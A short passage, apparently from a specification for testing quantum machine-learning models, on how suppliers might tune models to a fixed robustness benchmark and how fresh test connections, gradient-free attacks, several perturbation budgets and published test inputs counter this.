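Suppliers also have an incentive to tune their models to any fixed test. *Benchmarking Quantum Computers* (2024) applies to quantum benchmarks a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people use it for control, and warns that poorly designed benchmarks could distort research priorities. In this clause, new connections for each test prevent a supplier from memorizing the answers, and the gradient-free attack makes it harder to pass by hiding gradients. A supplier could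 still train specifically against changes of 0.1 radians and leave the model weak at 0.15. The tester could also measure accuracy at several larger budgets and report the results without making them part of the pass mark.

Secret test inputs also make it harder for outsiders to check the result. After the test, the buyer could publish the inputs, their attacked versions and the raw counts, and use new inputs next time.
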